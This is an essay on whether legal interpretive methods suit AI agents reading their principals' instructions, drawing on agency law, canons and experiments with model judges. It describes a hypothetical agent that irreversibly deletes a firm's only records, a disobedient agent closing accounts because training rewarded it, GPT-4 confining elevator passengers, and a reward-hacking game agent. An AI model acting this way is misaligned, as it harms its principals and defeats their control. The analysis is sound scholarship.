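# Why legal interpretive doctrines transfer imperfectly to AI agents

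## Legal interpretation, AI agents and the argument in outline

Legal interpretation is deciding what a text with legal force means and how it applies to particular facts. Courts interpret statutes, contracts, wills, and even a letter telling an employee what to buy. Over several centuries, judges have developed rules and habits for doing this. Several researchers in law and computer science now propose that AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, should use some of these rules to interpret that person's instructions. But the rules developed in and around courts, and an AI agent has no court to decide what an instruction means.

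### Terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation that gives the instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is part of a summary of American common law that courts often follow. Under it, an agency relationship begins when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. A shop owner who sends a bookkeeper to renew the lease is a principal. A firm that gives software its passwords and tells it to pay the invoices is also a principal, in a looser sense.

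That software is an *AI agent*, a term Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses for AI systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. A system that logs in and cancels a subscription is an AI agent, while a chatbot that explains how to cancel it is not. The software is an agent only in the engineer's sense, not the legal one, because the Restatement classes computer programs, at least "at present", as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt uses agency law to understand the problems and does not claim that it governs the software.

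An *interpretive doctrine* is a legal rule or accepted method for settling what a text means or how it applies. The one closest to an AI agent's work is the Restatement's test for whether an agent has read an instruction reasonably. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free teaching text, reprints and explains the test. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the words in context. That context includes the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty. An agent told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's account, but the instruction doesn't authorize the agent to sell a house.

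A *canon* is a short interpretive maxim, such as reading a general word in the light of the specific words before it. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law on stolen motor vehicles did not cover a stolen aeroplane. The law listed automobiles, trucks and motorcycles before its general words about self-propelled vehicles. Canons are presumptions, not fixed rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) explains, and they can clash. Take the order "cancel the software licences and the cloud storage we no longer use". Under the series-qualifier canon, "we no longer use" applies to everything in the list, so licences still in use are kept. Under the rule of the last antecedent, it applies only to the storage, so every licence is cancelled. The Supreme Court has relied on both canons, and which one fits depends on context, including punctuation and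 how similar the listed items are.

In *adjudication*, a neutral official decides a dispute after hearing both sides. A judge might decide, for example, whether a landlord or tenant must pay for a broken boiler. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) considers whether the essence of adjudication lies in the office of judge or in the way the affected parties take part, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments.

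A *remedy* is what the court then orders to repair or compensate the wrong. The tenant might recover the price of the repair as damages. Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996), under *Remedy*, also lists injunctions and orders to perform a contract. A *precedent* is an earlier decision that later decision-makers must or should follow. If an appeal court has held that "the premises" in a standard lease includes the boiler, the next tenant can rely on that decision. Under the glossary entry *Precedent* from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the landlord would have to show that the earlier case was wrong or differed in some significant way.

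### An instruction to cancel subscriptions

Suppose the owner of a small business tells an AI agent to "cancel the subscriptions we no longer use". The agent can see the firm's card statements and the administrator page of each service. It has to decide what counts as use, and it treats a service as unused if nobody has logged in for 90 days. It cancels several subscriptions, including one to an old document storage service that held the only copy of the firm's old records. The vendor closes the account and deletes the records.

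The 90-day test is practical because an agent can count log-ins, and most of the services it cancelled were probably unneeded. But people also use a thing by storing something in it, as a firm uses a safe even on days when nobody opens it. *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction* (2015) lists the canon that words bear their ordinary, everyday meaning unless the context indicates otherwise, but everyday English allows both readings of "use".

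Instructions to agents normally leave gaps. Kolt discusses an order to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The order leaves open which platform the agent may use, what kinds of transaction it may enter and which customers it may target. Human agents use discretion to fill such gaps, and Kolt expects that AI agents will have to do the same.

### Misreading, forgetting and disobeying

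The agent in the example *misread* its instruction, in that it acted on a wrong view of what the words meant. Suppose instead that the owner had begun a long session with the line "leave anything with archives alone". The agent could have lost the same records by forgetting that instruction, if the line had dropped out of the text the model was working from by the time the agent reached the document store. It could also have lost them by disobeying, if it still had the line, took it to cover the store, and closed the account anyway because its training had rewarded closing accounts.

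Asking the agent just before the cancellation what the owner wants done with the document store would usually distinguish the cases, provided the agent answered honestly. An agent that has misread the order would give the wrong answer and stand by it. An agent that has forgotten would also answer wrongly, but would correct itself once someone showed it the missing line. A disobedient agent would answer correctly and cancel anyway.

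The distinction matters because interpretive doctrine can help only when an agent misreads an instruction. A better account of "use" does not restore a lost line of text or make an agent comply. The Restatement also separates interpretation from obedience, with one section on how an agent may reasonably understand instructions and another on the duty to obey lawful ones.

Real AI systems also misread rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a dialogue in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played the operator of an elevator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. It had the rules in view and was trying to follow them, but it read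 a ban on letting humans come to harm as a reason to confine two of them. It let them out only after a later prompt stated that some time had passed.

### How a court would read the same words

A Colorado case from the 1930s shows how the dispute would go if a human contractor had taken the subscriptions job and adopted the same 90-day test, with the same result, and the owner had sued.

The Union Savings and Loan Association, a Wyoming lender, approved a $3,000 loan on a Colorado property. It sent its local agent, B. T. Smith, cheques and several letters about the taxes and the paving and sewer charges he was to pay off. Smith paid the overdue taxes and the current instalment of each charge. The lender said its instructions had required more, and sued for $427.62 plus interest. The trial judge directed the jury to find for the lender, and Smith took the case to the state's Supreme Court.

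Justice Bouck (1935), in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n*, first asked whether the letters were reasonably open to two meanings. He found that they were, because the $551.60 the lender had sent for taxes and charges could not have covered everything it later said it wanted paid. He then asked whether Smith's reading was reasonable. Smith had twice written to say how he understood the job, and the lender had never corrected him. Paying instalments before they fell due would also have been unusual in Colorado. Smith won, because the principal bears the loss when an agent acts on a reasonable but mistaken reading of an ambiguous order. If the order had been clear, Smith's undisputed honesty would not have helped him.

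A court hearing the subscriptions case would collect the messages between owner and contractor and hear each side's account. It might also take evidence on what people in the trade mean by an unused subscription. The court could easily establish that "use" is ambiguous. The parties would mainly dispute whether the contractor read the word reasonably, and small facts would decide that question.

If the contractor had emailed "I'm treating anything without a log-in for 90 days as unused" and the owner had not objected, the case would look like Smith's. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia likewise held that a jury could infer from principals' silence that they had assented to a contract their agents had made. If the vendor's page had warned the contractor that closing the account would delete its files, that warning would be a circumstance he had notice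 of. He could have asked, and Kolt notes that the common law sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification.

The scope of the contractor's authority also matters. In one of Open Casebook's examples, an agent hired to buy rare books may sign the purchase contract but has no authority to accept a clause in it that waives the principal's right to a trial over unrelated claims. Destroying the only copy of a firm's records seems like a similar overreach for a contractor hired to save subscription fees. The owner should win if the contractor saw the warning, but would probably lose if the contractor had announced his test and worked only from a list of bills.

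The winner would get money at most. The records would still be gone, but an appeal court's published opinion would give the next contractor some guidance on what "use" covers.

### The objection

Much of this no longer applies when an AI agent takes the contractor's place. The objection to borrowing legal doctrines is as follows.

1. Legal reading, in its developed form, happens after the event, before a neutral judge who has heard both sides.
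2. Remedies back it. A wrong reading costs somebody something, and the injured party may get something in return.
3. Decisions accumulate as precedent, which later courts apply, refine and sometimes correct.
4. The readers share a professional culture. Lawyers and judges learn from similar training when a canon fits and when applying it would be foolish.
5. The process is slow, with time for evidence, argument and second thoughts.
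6. An AI agent reads alone and fast, often in many copies at once, for principals who may be unable to contest what it has done.
7. The reasons for many interpretive doctrines depend on one or more of the features of legal reading in premises 1 to 5.

Therefore the reasons for a doctrine do not automatically carry over when an AI agent applies it.

The core of this argument comes from He and colleagues, who write that legal systems limit ambiguity through institutional safeguards such as appellate review, and that the methods developers use to train models to follow written principles have nothing comparable. They are discussing the rules developers write for a model, but the owner's one-line message has even less to guide its interpretation. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a summary of the same research by Nadeem, He and colleagues, reports that for 20 of 56 rules, the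 models tested lacked consensus on more than half of the scenarios. This is good evidence that competent readers disagree when nothing constrains their interpretations, though it doesn't show which reading was right.

Kolt adds reasons to doubt that the usual controls on human agents would fill the gap. AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, so there is no obvious reason the threat of damages or prison would deter them. Monitoring them is costly when they work at superhuman speed and scale. Legal incentives also target motivation, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. The subscriptions case fits this well, because the agent had nothing to gain from deleting the records.

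The most obvious difference is speed. In the Colorado loan dispute, which was over $427.62, the lender sent its first letter about the loan in March 1931 and sued in February 1934, and the final ruling came in October 1935. An AI agent can decide in seconds what "use" means, and the owner may not learn that the records are gone until an auditor asks for them.

The weak point is premise 7. A list of differences between courts and software proves nothing by itself, because a doctrine might rest on reasons that have nothing to do with courts. The rule that an agent should read a word the way it knows the principal means it seems to be of that kind. The rule that protected Smith does depend on courts. It puts the loss from a reasonable misreading on the principal, which is tolerable because someone other than Smith decides whether his reading was reasonable. An agent that applied the rule to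 itself would be deciding whether its own reading was reasonable.

Premise 1 also needs care, because the human contractor read the instruction alone too, and most disputes never reach a judge. If courts shape how contractors read instructions, they do so mainly through the prospect of a lawsuit. The objection therefore works only if AI agents face neither this prospect nor anything like it.

### Three conclusions

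The view, held by some, that the doctrines transfer unchanged is most plausible for canons that describe how people ordinarily use words, which should serve any competent reader. But the Congressional Research Service lists other justifications for canons, including predictability for those who live under the law and the protection of constitutional values. The rule of lenity, by which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, exists partly to give people fair warning before the state punishes them. The subscriptions case has no defendant for it to protect. Even the linguistic canons may not match real usage. One presumes that no word in a statute is redundant, yet the Supreme Court has conceded that redundancy is common in statutory drafting.

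Others hold that the doctrines transfer only with substitutes for the missing institutions. He and colleagues built two such substitutes. One rewrites ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement among a panel of model interpreters, in imitation of agency rulemaking. The other adds interpretive constraints to the prompt, in imitation of the canons that guide judges. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, both made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent. Consistency is useful, but a panel could still unanimously misread "use" as logging in. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the case for borrowing legal methods, leans the same way. It pairs those methods with testing and outside oversight, and leaves open whether laws made for humans can be productively applied to AI systems. In the subscriptions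 example, a modest substitute could be for the agent to send the owner its list and its test of "use", wait a week, and export the data before closing anything.

The third conclusion is that AI agents should not borrow the doctrines at all. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern, whom Kolt quotes, makes a related argument about liability, that agency law "needlessly complicates" the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms. The corresponding argument about interpretation would be that agents should take only reversible steps and ask about everything else.

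The numbered argument shows at most that nobody may assume the reasons for a doctrine still hold when it is applied to AI agents. Some doctrines could still transfer unaided, and others with help. To reject them all, a critic would also have to show that no substitute is good enough and that agents interpret better without legal doctrine than with it. An agent without doctrine still has to decide what "use" means, and it may come up with something like a 90-day log-in test.

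## The case for borrowing legal methods

No instruction is complete. The owner who wrote "cancel the subscriptions we no longer use" did not define "use", mention saving the data first, or address an annual plan with ten months left. A line on each would have helped, but it would also have raised new questions. Lawyers have worked with incomplete texts for centuries, and several researchers think AI agents could learn from their methods.

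### Why instructions have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the economic concept of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. People almost never write one. They fail to foresee some circumstances, and they leave out others because working out and drafting the terms isn't worth the effort. Some facts are too expensive to prove in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate or let a judge fill it once more is known. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the buyer presumably doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas.

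Most of these reasons apply equally to a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, so better engineering would reduce them but not eliminate them.

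A sentence in English conveys more information than a score because the reader can use knowledge of the world to interpret it. But it has gaps for the same reasons a score does. The business owner probably never thought about the old archive, and listing every service that might hold one would have been tedious.

### Household orders in legal argument

Legal writers have long used household orders to explain how readers fill such gaps. In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), the German-American jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". The servant understands that the money is for the meat and is not a present. He also understands that he should buy the sort of meat the household usually puts in soup, pay a fair price, go to the usual butcher or somewhere convenient, and bring back the change. Lieber listed eight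 of these unstated understandings and added that if the housekeeper had spelled them all out, each would have needed further explanation, without end.

The example supports borrowing legal methods because it shows that interpreting a law takes the same skill as interpreting a household order. If legal interpretation is a more careful version of what the servant does, it should suit an AI agent sent to buy groceries or cancel subscriptions.

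Justice Amy Coney Barrett used a similar example in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a student loan forgiveness plan. Her concurring opinion defended the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before a government agency makes a decision of vast economic or political importance. She imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park and they spend a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might fit the literal instruction but doubted that it fit a reasonable understanding of it. Context could change the answer, for instance if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter.

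Barrett offered this as common sense, and the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Daniel Walters and Brian Slocum tested it in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024) by surveying ordinary Americans about the babysitter example. Most respondents did not think the babysitter had violated the instruction.

The survey shows that a judge's sense of what an everyday order means can differ from that of the people who give such orders, and an AI agent works for those people. If a doctrine rests on a false claim about ordinary understanding, an agent that follows it will misread instructions. The survey doesn't show that the trip was a good idea, and a parent might be furious about something that broke no instruction.

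### Nay: law as a record of how people state goals

Most early work on AI and law was about regulating AI or using it to automate legal tasks. *Law Informs Code* (Nay 2023, first posted in 2022) proposed a third approach, in which AI systems would learn from law how people express goals and how others interpret them. AI developers cannot write if-then rules for everything a system will meet, just as legislators cannot predict every case their statutes will cover.

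According to Nay, the law handles this largely by using standards as well as rules. "Do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Standards work when both sides share an idea of what is reasonable. In Nay's example, a layperson can ask a biologist to run an experiment and keep side effects to a reasonable level because they share that idea, even though the biologist knows far more biology.

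Rules also leave more room for interpretation than they seem to. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. When the programs ran on the same driving data, they differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued.

Nay also anticipates the objection that law is of little use without enforcement. He answers that an AI system can use law as a set of methods for interpreting incomplete directions, whether or not anyone threatens it with a penalty. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person can learn a lot about reading contracts from old cases without ever being sued.

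Nay prefers law to surveys or the ethical views of AI developers because legal questions have verifiable answers, ultimately from a court. That gives an agent a large record of settled disputes to learn from. But the record doesn't settle what the owner meant by "use" in last Tuesday's message, because no court has ruled on that message and none is likely to.

### Caputo: models compared with judges

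Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models directly with judges. In his simplified picture, a judge with a new case looks first at statutes or constitutions and then at precedents. She works out the pattern in the earlier decisions and extends it to the new facts. If several extensions fit equally well, she chooses between them based on considerations such as justice and policy. She then gives her reasons, which later judges can use.

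Caputo finds the same structure in a language model. The training data corresponds to precedent, the user's prompt to the new case, and the model's answer to the judge's holding. Alignment, the work of getting models to follow human values, matters most where several answers fit the data and some of them are harmful. For example, a recipe for anthrax may be the most likely continuation of a prompt, but developers train the model to refuse.

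Caputo then pairs two theories of law with two ways of training models. He compares Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret law in light of its underlying principles to Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. He compares Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy to training that draws on repositories of past cases.

The comparison helps show where a model has discretion, but it fits less well when applied to constraint. A judge may have to follow a precedent she disagrees with, and she can say openly that she is doing so. Training data shapes a model's answers, but it doesn't create an obligation that the model can cite or that someone else can hold it to.

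### Kolt and colleagues: methods, and admitted limits

Kolt and colleagues divide the field into three parts. AI systems could obey the content of law, use its methods of interpretation, or copy legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a principal. The second part covers three families of method. Interpreters can reason by analogy, comparing a new situation with decided cases. They can use textualism and the canons to stay close to the words, or purposive methods to work out what a text is for and what principles lie behind it.

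Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose standing instructions include "respect privacy". A user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts from publicly available information. They suggest that the system should look at similar past cases and ask what the phrase is meant to achieve. A purposive reader would probably refuse, because unmasking people clearly invades their privacy. A strict textualist might answer that public information isn't private. The legal methods help organise the question, but somebody still has to choose among them.

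Kolt and colleagues say that the advantages of their approach come mainly from the public legitimacy of law. That legitimacy is a good reason to make an AI system obey a statute passed by an elected legislature, but a weaker reason to apply statutory canons to a shop owner's private message. The case for using them there has to be that they help the agent understand what the owner wants.

Proponents of borrowing legal methods also admit several limits. Lawmakers write most laws with human abilities and limitations in mind, and they expect only partial enforcement. An autonomous vehicle that obeyed every traffic law might not speed in a medical emergency, even if most people would want it to. Legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to software. And the lawmakers who wrote existing laws did not anticipate billions of agents making very small decisions.

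These are mostly points about the content of law, but they also affect interpretation. Suppose an office has a rule that all purchases need approval. The rule is bearable partly because nobody asks for approval to buy a box of pens. An AI agent that read the rule literally and never bent it could send the manager forty requests a day. The wording would be unchanged, but the people who wrote it were relying on readers to ignore it sometimes.

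### An experiment with 56 rules

The proposals so far are arguments by analogy, but He et al. tested whether legal methods change how models read rules. They studied Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and a model later judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Developers train on the results, so how a model reads the principles affects how the finished system behaves.

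He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models as direct rules. For example, a principle to choose the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" became a rule that the response must encourage those things. For situations, they randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations of moderate length from WildChat.

Five openly available models, all released in 2024 or 2025, then acted as judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. Each judge received a rule, a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, and answered yes or no to whether the response followed the rule.

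The researchers first ran all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, with no advice on interpretation. In this run, as mentioned earlier, 20 rules split the panel in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 21% of conversations on a rule about respecting freedom of thought and religion.

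Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all. A response that explains how to fix a spreadsheet doesn't recognise a right to equality. One judge may mark that as a breach, and another may think the rule doesn't apply. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies.

### How the experiment measured disagreement

Counting the conversations with a dissent treats a 4–1 split and a 3–2 split alike. He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of answers is. If *p* is the share of judges who give each answer, the entropy is

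H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the possible answers, here yes and no. Suppose three judges say a response complies and two say it doesn't. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so

H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97

A 4–1 split gives about 0.72, and a unanimous panel gives 0. The maximum of 1 requires an even split, which is impossible with five judges.

The researchers averaged this figure over all the conversations for each rule. The equality rule scored 0.81, so on average the panel was more divided than in a 4–1 vote.

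### What the canons did

He and colleagues next wrote twelve interpretive strategies as short prompts. A "narrow" prompt, based on textualism, instructed the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose. A "broad" prompt, based on purposivism, instructed it to serve the rule's purpose even if that meant departing somewhat from the literal text. The other ten adapted individual canons from *Reading Law*, a book by Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner.

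The researchers also checked how models interpret rules without such advice. They took conversations where the narrow and broad prompts led a model to opposite answers, and looked at which answer it gave with neither prompt. All five models favoured the broad reading on average, though most favoured the narrow one on a few rules. A model without a doctrine therefore has habits of interpretation that nobody chose and that vary from rule to rule. This is one of the better arguments for giving it a doctrine, since people can at least inspect and criticise a written one.

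The researchers then tried all twelve strategies on the five rules that had divided the panel most, using the full 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy without guidance and with the most and least helpful strategies.

| Rule (shortened) | No guidance | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
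| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad and harmonization tied) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Negative implication means that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. Surplus meaning requires giving every word some effect, and harmonization requires reading the parts of a text so that they fit together. Omitted case means not stretching a rule to matters it doesn't cover. Consistent usage means that a repeated word has the same meaning throughout.

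On each rule, the best strategy cut disagreement by a quarter to a third, a real effect for a few lines of text. But no strategy was best on every rule. Negative implication helped most on two rules and least on another. The researchers used thousands of test conversations to find the best strategy for each rule, and an agent with a single message from its principal can't run such a test.

Average disagreement can also fall even as new disagreement appears. For each strategy, He and colleagues took the fall in entropy per conversation where the judges had disagreed before and subtracted the rise per conversation where they had agreed. On the rule about humanity's benefit, all twelve strategies lowered average disagreement, but only surplus meaning had a positive result on this second measure. The other eleven raised entropy more, per conversation, where the judges had agreed than they lowered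 it where the judges had disagreed. The averages still improved because the judges had initially agreed on so few conversations.

It is also unclear whether the canons worked for the reasons they work in law. Negative implication applies to lists, yet it did best on the rule about flexibility and human control, which is not really a list. The prompt may simply have pushed the judges in the same direction, toward strictness. The researchers asked them only for a yes or no and a confidence score, so there are no explanations to check.

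### What rewriting the rules did

The second method changed the rule and kept the judge the same. The panel was a single model, a version of Qwen, which judged each response twelve times, once under each strategy. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the rule. In one version, the researchers trained this smaller model with a reward weighted 80% on agreement among the twelve judgments and 20% on staying close to the rule's original wording.

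The researchers reworded the five rules on which these readings differed most, then tested the new wordings on the 5,000 conversations. They used the best revisions among those that a majority of human annotators thought had kept the original meaning.

| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone torture or slavery | 0.265 | 0.027 |
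| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe anyone's privacy or property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates freedom of thought or religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

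The falls are much larger than those from the canons, although the two sets of figures come from different panels and different rules. In the first row, the original rule requires a response to oppose torture, while the revised rule only requires it not to promote torture. A reply about a spreadsheet arguably fails the first rule and plainly satisfies the second, so the readings may agree more because the revised rule is easier to satisfy. Seven annotators rated how much this revision changed the rule's meaning, from −1 (significant change) to 1 (little change), and their average was 0.43.

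An alternative method, which prompted the smaller model without training it, made a bigger mistake. It turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include an original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can agree closely on whether a response contains a song, but most of the annotators rejected the requirement, with an average score of −0.86.

He and colleagues rightly conclude that greater consistency does not guarantee fidelity to what the rule's author intended. For example, the 90-day log-in test would score very well on the entropy measure as a rewrite of "no longer use", whether or not it matched the author's intent.

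The experiment has other limitations. The researchers say they chose the twelve strategies ad hoc, and they took situations only from WildChat. The judge models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and current models might disagree less. The experiment is still good evidence that a sentence or two of legal method can change how a model reads a rule, but it is not evidence that the new reading is closer to what the rule's author wanted.

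### Who supplies the unwritten terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept the comparison between contracts and AI but disagree that incomplete contracts work because of the methods used to read them. Their example is a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. After the robot is trained, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because doing so doesn't affect its reward.

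A worker paid for each box she carries will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's explanation, the written agreement is only part of her contract, and courts and custom supply the rest as implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, get a bad reputation with other employers, have to pay for the damage, or simply feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, and they expect a neutral process to fill any gaps. So the employer can safely forget to mention vases, and the worker can trust that nobody will expect her to finish the job if the employer locks her out.

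A rule about vases, or a general rule against disturbing things, would not be enough for the robot. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system must be able to predict whether a community would condemn an action in the circumstances, and must count that condemnation against the action. They doubt that fines or lost business could easily be made to work on machines. A built-in penalty that works like guilt in people seems more feasible to them.

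Nay cites their paper but draws a different lesson from it. He wants AI systems to learn from the standards and data the legal system has already produced. The two approaches overlap, since court records are one way to find out what a community condemns. But those records cover only the questions people have already brought to court, and new gaps keep appearing. Courts can deal with such gaps in human contracts, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left "for another day" whether robots would need specialised legal institutions of their own.

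## Reading to judge a dispute and reading to act

The first premise of the objection is that legal methods of interpretation developed around the work of courts, such as filling a gap in a contract to decide, after the event, which of two parties wins. If so, these methods may not suit an AI agent, which fills a gap in its instructions to decide what to do next and then does it.

### Conduct rules and decision rules

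The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed that a law against theft contains two commands: "Let no man steal," addressed to everyone, and "Let the judge cause whoever is convicted of stealing to be hanged," addressed to the judge. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen (1984) built an account of criminal law on this observation in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*. A conduct rule guides the people who must act, and a decision rule guides the official who judges what they did.

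Dan-Cohen points out that a judge who sentences a thief is following a rule about what to do with thieves. This is separate from the conduct rule against stealing, which she isn't following because she isn't deciding whether to steal. Lawmakers can choose how closely the two rules match.

Dan-Cohen sorts rules into the two kinds by imagining that the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, and that lawmakers send each room its own messages. His leading example is duress, the defence for someone who commits a crime under threat. Lawmakers would tell the judges not to punish such a person, since the judges might have given in too. They would not tell the public, because people under threat might then give in more easily, so duress is a decision rule. In practice, people do hear about the defence, and it may weaken the ban on the crime. Dan-Cohen calls this a side effect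 on conduct.

Dan-Cohen limited his claims to criminal law and did not sort interpretive doctrines, though he thought the distinction held generally. His test is easy to apply to them. If the contractor from the subscriptions example and the judge were in separate rooms, the contractor would hear something like "find out what the owner means by 'use' and go by that". The judge would hear the rule from Smith's case, that the principal bears the loss when an agent reasonably misreads an ambiguous order. We would not want the contractor to hear that rule, because he might then stop at the first defensible reading.

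Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party who drafted it. That makes some sense for a judge choosing between two companies, since the drafter could have been clearer. An agent that adopted the rule would resolve every doubt in its owner's message against her, because she wrote it. The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, is also suited to judging disputes. An agent should not tell a person wondering whether a deal is fraud that doubtful cases go his way.

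Canons about ordinary usage, by contrast, can guide people acting on a text as well as judges. If people really do read a general word in the light of the specific words beside it, both groups should know that. Dan-Cohen allows that a rule can be both a conduct rule and a decision rule, and adds that its wording does not settle which it is. Judges developed most interpretive doctrines for judging, so the premise is right to call them decision rules. But only some are decision rules alone, mainly the ones that favour one side or allocate a loss.

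There is also a good reason for the two kinds of rule to agree. People often treat a conduct rule as a forecast of what courts will do, so a court that departs from it may disappoint them unfairly. This matters a great deal for commercial contracts, which lawyers draft with a court in mind, but much less for a one-line message from a business owner who has never thought about a judge.

### The position of the reader

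A judge interprets the instruction "cancel the subscriptions we no longer use" after a cancellation has led the vendor to delete records that everyone now knows mattered. The judge has also heard from two lawyers who each looked hard for weaknesses in the other's reading, and is paid the same whoever wins.

The agent knows less than a judge does when it has to choose. It may never have opened the document store, and it can't tell whether an auditor will want the contents. Nobody argues for keeping the account unless the agent makes that argument itself. If its developers rewarded finished tasks in training, it may also favor readings that let it finish. And it carries out its own reading, so a wrong view of "use" leads directly to a closed account.

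A judge has to work out what a contractor could have known at the time and try to ignore how things turned out. An agent avoids this difficulty because it interprets its instructions before it acts. Judges also have fewer options than agents. A judge who finds the arguments evenly balanced still has to decide the case, so courts need tie-breakers such as the rule of lenity. An agent in doubt needs a tie-breaker only if it can't ask, wait, or do just the clear part of the task, such as cancelling the nine subscriptions the instruction obviously covers and leaving the tenth alone.

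In *Interpretation and Institutions*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2003) criticize legal scholars for debating interpretation through large ideas about democracy, authority or the nature of language. Those ideas rule out almost no reasonable method, and they cannot settle a practical question such as what "cause cancer" means in a statute. They want scholars to ask which institution is reading and what happens when it uses one method or another.

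On this view, an argument for a method is always partly an argument about the people who will use it. For example, textualists tend to ignore the debates that led up to a statute, and a good reason might be that busy judges misread those debates or find in them whatever they hoped to find. That reason is specific to judges. An AI agent can read a firm's entire correspondence in minutes, and it might do better or worse with the background than without it. Kolt and colleagues note that textualist tools define which sources a decision-maker may consult, but a limit that suits a court does not obviously suit an agent that could message the author of the text.

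Others have applied the same reasoning to particular institutions. Katyal (2001) argues that Congress should read the US Constitution in ways that courts should not, because of features that only Congress has. Mashaw, in *Agency Statutory Interpretation*, argues that responsible interpretation differs between government agencies and courts because they occupy different positions.

A *Reply* to Sunstein and Vermeule in the same law review accepted that institutions and consequences matter, but called the point obvious and denied that earlier scholars had neglected it. It also objected that Sunstein and Vermeule offered no feasible way to study the question better than their predecessors had. Scholars who start from the same concern can reach very different conclusions. Vermeule questions the capacities of judges, while Goradia (2025), in *From First-Best to Least-Worst*, argues on similarly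 unidealistic grounds that strong, independent judicial review is the least bad arrangement.

The complaint about feasibility is weaker for AI than for courts, because researchers can't rerun a judge's career under a different doctrine but can run a model on the same instructions with and without a canon, as He and colleagues did. Researchers could then ask the people who wrote the instructions which reading they meant.

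### Merchants who have fallen out

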